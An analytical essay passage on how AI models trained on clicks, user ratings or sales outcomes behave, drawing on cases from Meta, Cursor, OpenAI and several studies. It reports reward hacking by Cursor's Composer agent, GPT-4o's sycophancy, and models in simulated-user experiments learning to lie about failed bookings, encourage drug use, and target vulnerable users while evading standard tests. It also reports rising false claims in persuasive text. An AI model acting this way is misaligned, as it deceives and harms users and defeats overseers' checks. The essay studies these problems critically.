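Meta trained its writing model on clicks, even though its bidding software already optimized for conversions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for conversions and explain that conversions are too rare to be a usable signal. If 10,000 people see an ad, 300 click and six buy, a text that raised both numbers by 10% would add 30 clicks but less than one purchase, and chance alone often moves the number of purchases by two or three. A measure that is closer to what the advertiser wants can therefore take longer to learn from.

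The published results don't cover sales or whether AdLlama's ads were less accurate. An advertiser still has to approve each version before it runs, which should catch some false claims about its own product. AdLlama therefore combines the two instructions the shoe company could have given, because the software writes ads to get clicks and a person at the company accepts or rejects them.

### Code that programmers accept

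Cursor makes a code editor that suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company began to train the suggestion model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and it can decline to suggest anything.

In their simplified example, the model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

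0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones elsewhere in the code.

YouTube and Kuaishou trained their recommenders on logs left by earlier systems. Cursor instead releases a new version of the model, collects reactions to it and trains again, repeating the cycle every one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

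A model that learns from millions of decisions to accept or reject code suggestions can learn what looks right to programmers rather than what works, because a programmer may accept a suggestion and find the bug a week later. The objective still looks output-directed, because programmers are judging the code itself.

Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. The company can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports A/B tests in which Composer's edits survived in the user's code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Survival is closer to a real-world outcome than acceptance is, because it depends on what people do with the code afterwards.

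Composer also found ways to raise its score without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. When monitoring showed that it was making far fewer edits, Cursor fixed the problem by changing the reward.

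Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated task, because people who are trying to get something done will notice. That seems right for an agent that stops editing files, but real users provide much less protection against a trick they enjoy.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

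OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. But OpenAI also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

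OpenAI's tests before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it used much the same evidence as the new reward, namely what people liked at the time.

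OpenAI changed the updated model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. The company published no estimate of how many people followed bad advice in the meantime. The case is good evidence that optimizing partly for approval can change a widely used model in a way its maker didn't intend, but it doesn't establish how much harm resulted.

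In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it also committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. The first remedy still relies on an outcome but measures it over a longer period, while the second lets people who have inspected the model overrule the outcome metric.

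### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study how far this would go, because training a model to manipulate real people would be unethical. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation. The main model in the experiments was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained and at first behaved well in nearly every setting. The researchers repeatedly collected new conversations and trained the model on their ratings.

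| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the idea | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To claim that it had booked the trip, or to discourage the user from going |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
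| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then changed the first setting so that most users gave harmful encouragement bad ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost far more reward from the 98% than it gained from the 2%, but the model could treat the two groups differently because the conversations contained clues about each user's character.

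This kind of targeting is hard to detect with averages. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed little or no change in the trained models, and none when 2% of users were vulnerable.

The researchers tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing in safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This had little effect on the behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

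As in the simulations of recommenders that shift people's preferences, the researchers built in the weakness that the model exploited. They call the third setting in the table unrealistic, because users there enjoy the harmful activity and then rate the chatbot more highly. The experiments show that a model will learn to exploit such a weakness if some users have it and the model can recognize them, but not how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Unlike the preference-shifting recommenders, these models didn't need a long horizon to learn this behavior. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns, and training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce much more harm.

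### Competing for customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* tests what happens when models compete for an audience. Batu El and James Zou had two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each chose between two versions of each text. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience would think of both versions.

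The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the original model. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to look for false claims and checked its accuracy against human judgements.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Texts with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
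| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. In one example, a trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the reported figure was "at least 78".

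Some of the increases are very small in absolute terms. The researchers tested each model on 1,024 products, so Llama's increase in misrepresentation amounts to about three extra pitches. The clearest result is Qwen's on social media, where the number of posts with false claims rose from about 17 to 49. Llama gained readers on the same task while making fewer false claims. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but sold hardly any better.

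In one comparison, real people read pairs of product descriptions and said they would be more likely to buy from the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This suggests that the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to what sounds persuasive. But neither the real nor the simulated customers received a product, so nobody could return the watch case or leave a bad review when it turned out not to be silicone. Training on completed sales minus returns would penalize at least some of these false claims, but training on clicks, as Meta did, would not.

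### Paying for a resolved case

Customer service is the clearest example of companies selling a language model's work by the result. In 2023, Intercom, which makes customer-service software, introduced a price of $0.99 for each case its AI agent Fin resolves. In 2024, its competitor Zendesk announced prices based on resolved cases. Sierra, a start-up that builds agents for large companies, has charged for resolved cases and for other results, such as persuading a customer not to cancel. The client typically pays nothing for a case that the software has to pass to a person.

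Companies differ in how they decide whether a case is resolved. Under Intercom's original terms, a case counted if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help. Zendesk has used a language model to judge whether the agent dealt with the request, and Sierra agrees on the definition with each client.

A customer who leaves silently may be satisfied or may have given up. Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000 conversations, and 400 go to a person, 300 end with thanks and 300 end in silence. A client paying $0.99 for each of the 600 conversations that didn't go to a person would owe $594. If 100 of the silent customers had given up, the client would be paying about $1.19 for each of the 500 real resolutions. The supplier would also earn more by making it harder to reach a person. When advertisers pay per sale, they control the count and can under-report it,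 but here the supplier often decides first which cases count as resolved. The client has other evidence, such as repeat calls and complaints, and can change suppliers.

A price per resolved case doesn't show how the model was trained, just as an advertising bill doesn't show what the bidding software is optimized for. A supplier can train its agent to follow written instructions and use the number of resolved cases only for billing. Jiang and colleagues suggest resolution rates and satisfaction scores as rewards for customer-service agents, so suppliers could easily start training on the outcome they bill for. But the suggestion is a single sentence about future uses of their method, not evidence that any of these suppliers trains its agent this way.

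### Ads in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would show ads in ChatGPT. Advertisers at first paid per thousand impressions. In May, OpenAI added payment per click and described new tools for tracking purchases and sign-ups (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). The company said it wanted systems "accountable to real outcomes rather than impressions alone". Advertisers can now also set the software to optimize for one type of conversion.

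OpenAI introduced target CPA on 9 November, according to *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options* (Schwartz, 2026). Target CPA replaces the maximum bid per conversion, which OpenAI will retire on 1 January 2027. ChatGPT's ad business has gone from selling impressions to automated bidding for conversions in less than a year, a change that took the rest of the industry roughly two decades.

As at Meta, OpenAI's advertisers don't pay per conversion. *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, says they can pay per click or per impression while the software optimizes for conversions. It warns that choosing clicks "will lower your conversions". Part of the difference may come from how the software counts conversions. With payment per click, it optimizes only for conversions that follow a click, but with payment per impression it can also count people who saw the ad and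 bought later without clicking. A higher count therefore needn't mean that the ads caused more sales.

This is strong evidence that companies optimize for outcomes once they can record them, but weaker evidence that the practice will spread beyond advertising. OpenAI entered an existing market whose buyers were used to conversion bidding and could advertise elsewhere.

The objective also applies to the ads rather than to ChatGPT's answers. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several messages and runs the auctions. OpenAI says it labels the ads and keeps them separate from the answers. When it announced the ads, it promised they would not influence what ChatGPT tells people (Fortune, 2026). If it keeps that promise, an advertiser's conversion target can affect which ad appears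 beside an answer about running shoes but not which shoes the answer recommends.

Ads could still affect the answers indirectly, by making it more profitable to keep people talking. Five months before OpenAI announced ads, its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

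Return visits may be a better sign of value than long sessions, but a flattering chatbot might bring users back too. The policy also doesn't explain how OpenAI chooses between versions of a model. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the A/B test results it examines, but doesn't say which patterns or whether more use counts in a version's favour.

The incentive from advertising is growing. eMarketer's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights* put OpenAI's ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, up from a reported $100 million in March, and said the company was aiming for $2.5 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so the current rate is less than a dollar per user per year.

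### Training on tests and selling by subscription

Much language model training rewards the work itself. Jackson and colleagues describe simulated coding tasks as the primary way to train models like Composer, supplemented by users' reactions. For one type of task, Cursor removes a feature from a working program and asks the model to rebuild it. Cursor rewards the model for passing the program's tests, whether or not a customer ever uses the feature. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as it used for the previous version.

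Companies have a practical reason to prefer such tests, since a program can run thousands of them without waiting for anyone to react, and a failed attempt doesn't annoy a customer. In coding, at least, the availability of quick automated checks on finished work seems to have slowed the move towards outcome-based objectives. Such tests were never available for feeds, because no test can establish whether a video is the right one for a particular person at a particular time.

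Rewarding a model for the work itself doesn't prevent cheating. Cursor reports that training on many artificial tasks can lead to unexpected reward hacking, in which the model passes a task without doing the intended work. Reward hacking also appeared when Cursor based the reward on user reactions, so the choice between tests and user reactions depends partly on which method's mistakes are easier to find.

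Most AI companies still sell access to a model, by subscription or by usage, rather than charging for what the model achieves. OpenAI said in January, both in Fortune and to its own readers, that subscriptions remained its long-term priority, and it kept its $20 and $200 monthly plans and its business plans free of ads. A subscriber who gets an answer quickly and leaves pays as much that month as one who stays for hours, and costs less to serve.

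Renewal is an outcome that subscription sellers care about, and a company could train a model to increase renewals, much as Kuaishou trained its recommender on return visits. But renewals come at most once a month and depend on hundreds of conversations, so they would be a far weaker training signal than a thumbs-up.

Longer tasks may make user feedback more like an inspection. Composer's users react within about an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before anyone looks at the result. The model would then get fewer judgments, each on a complete piece of work. A programmer who carefully reviews a finished feature is more like the client approving an ad than like someone scrolling through a feed, but the training data would record the same approval if the programmer only glanced at the feature and clicked "accept".
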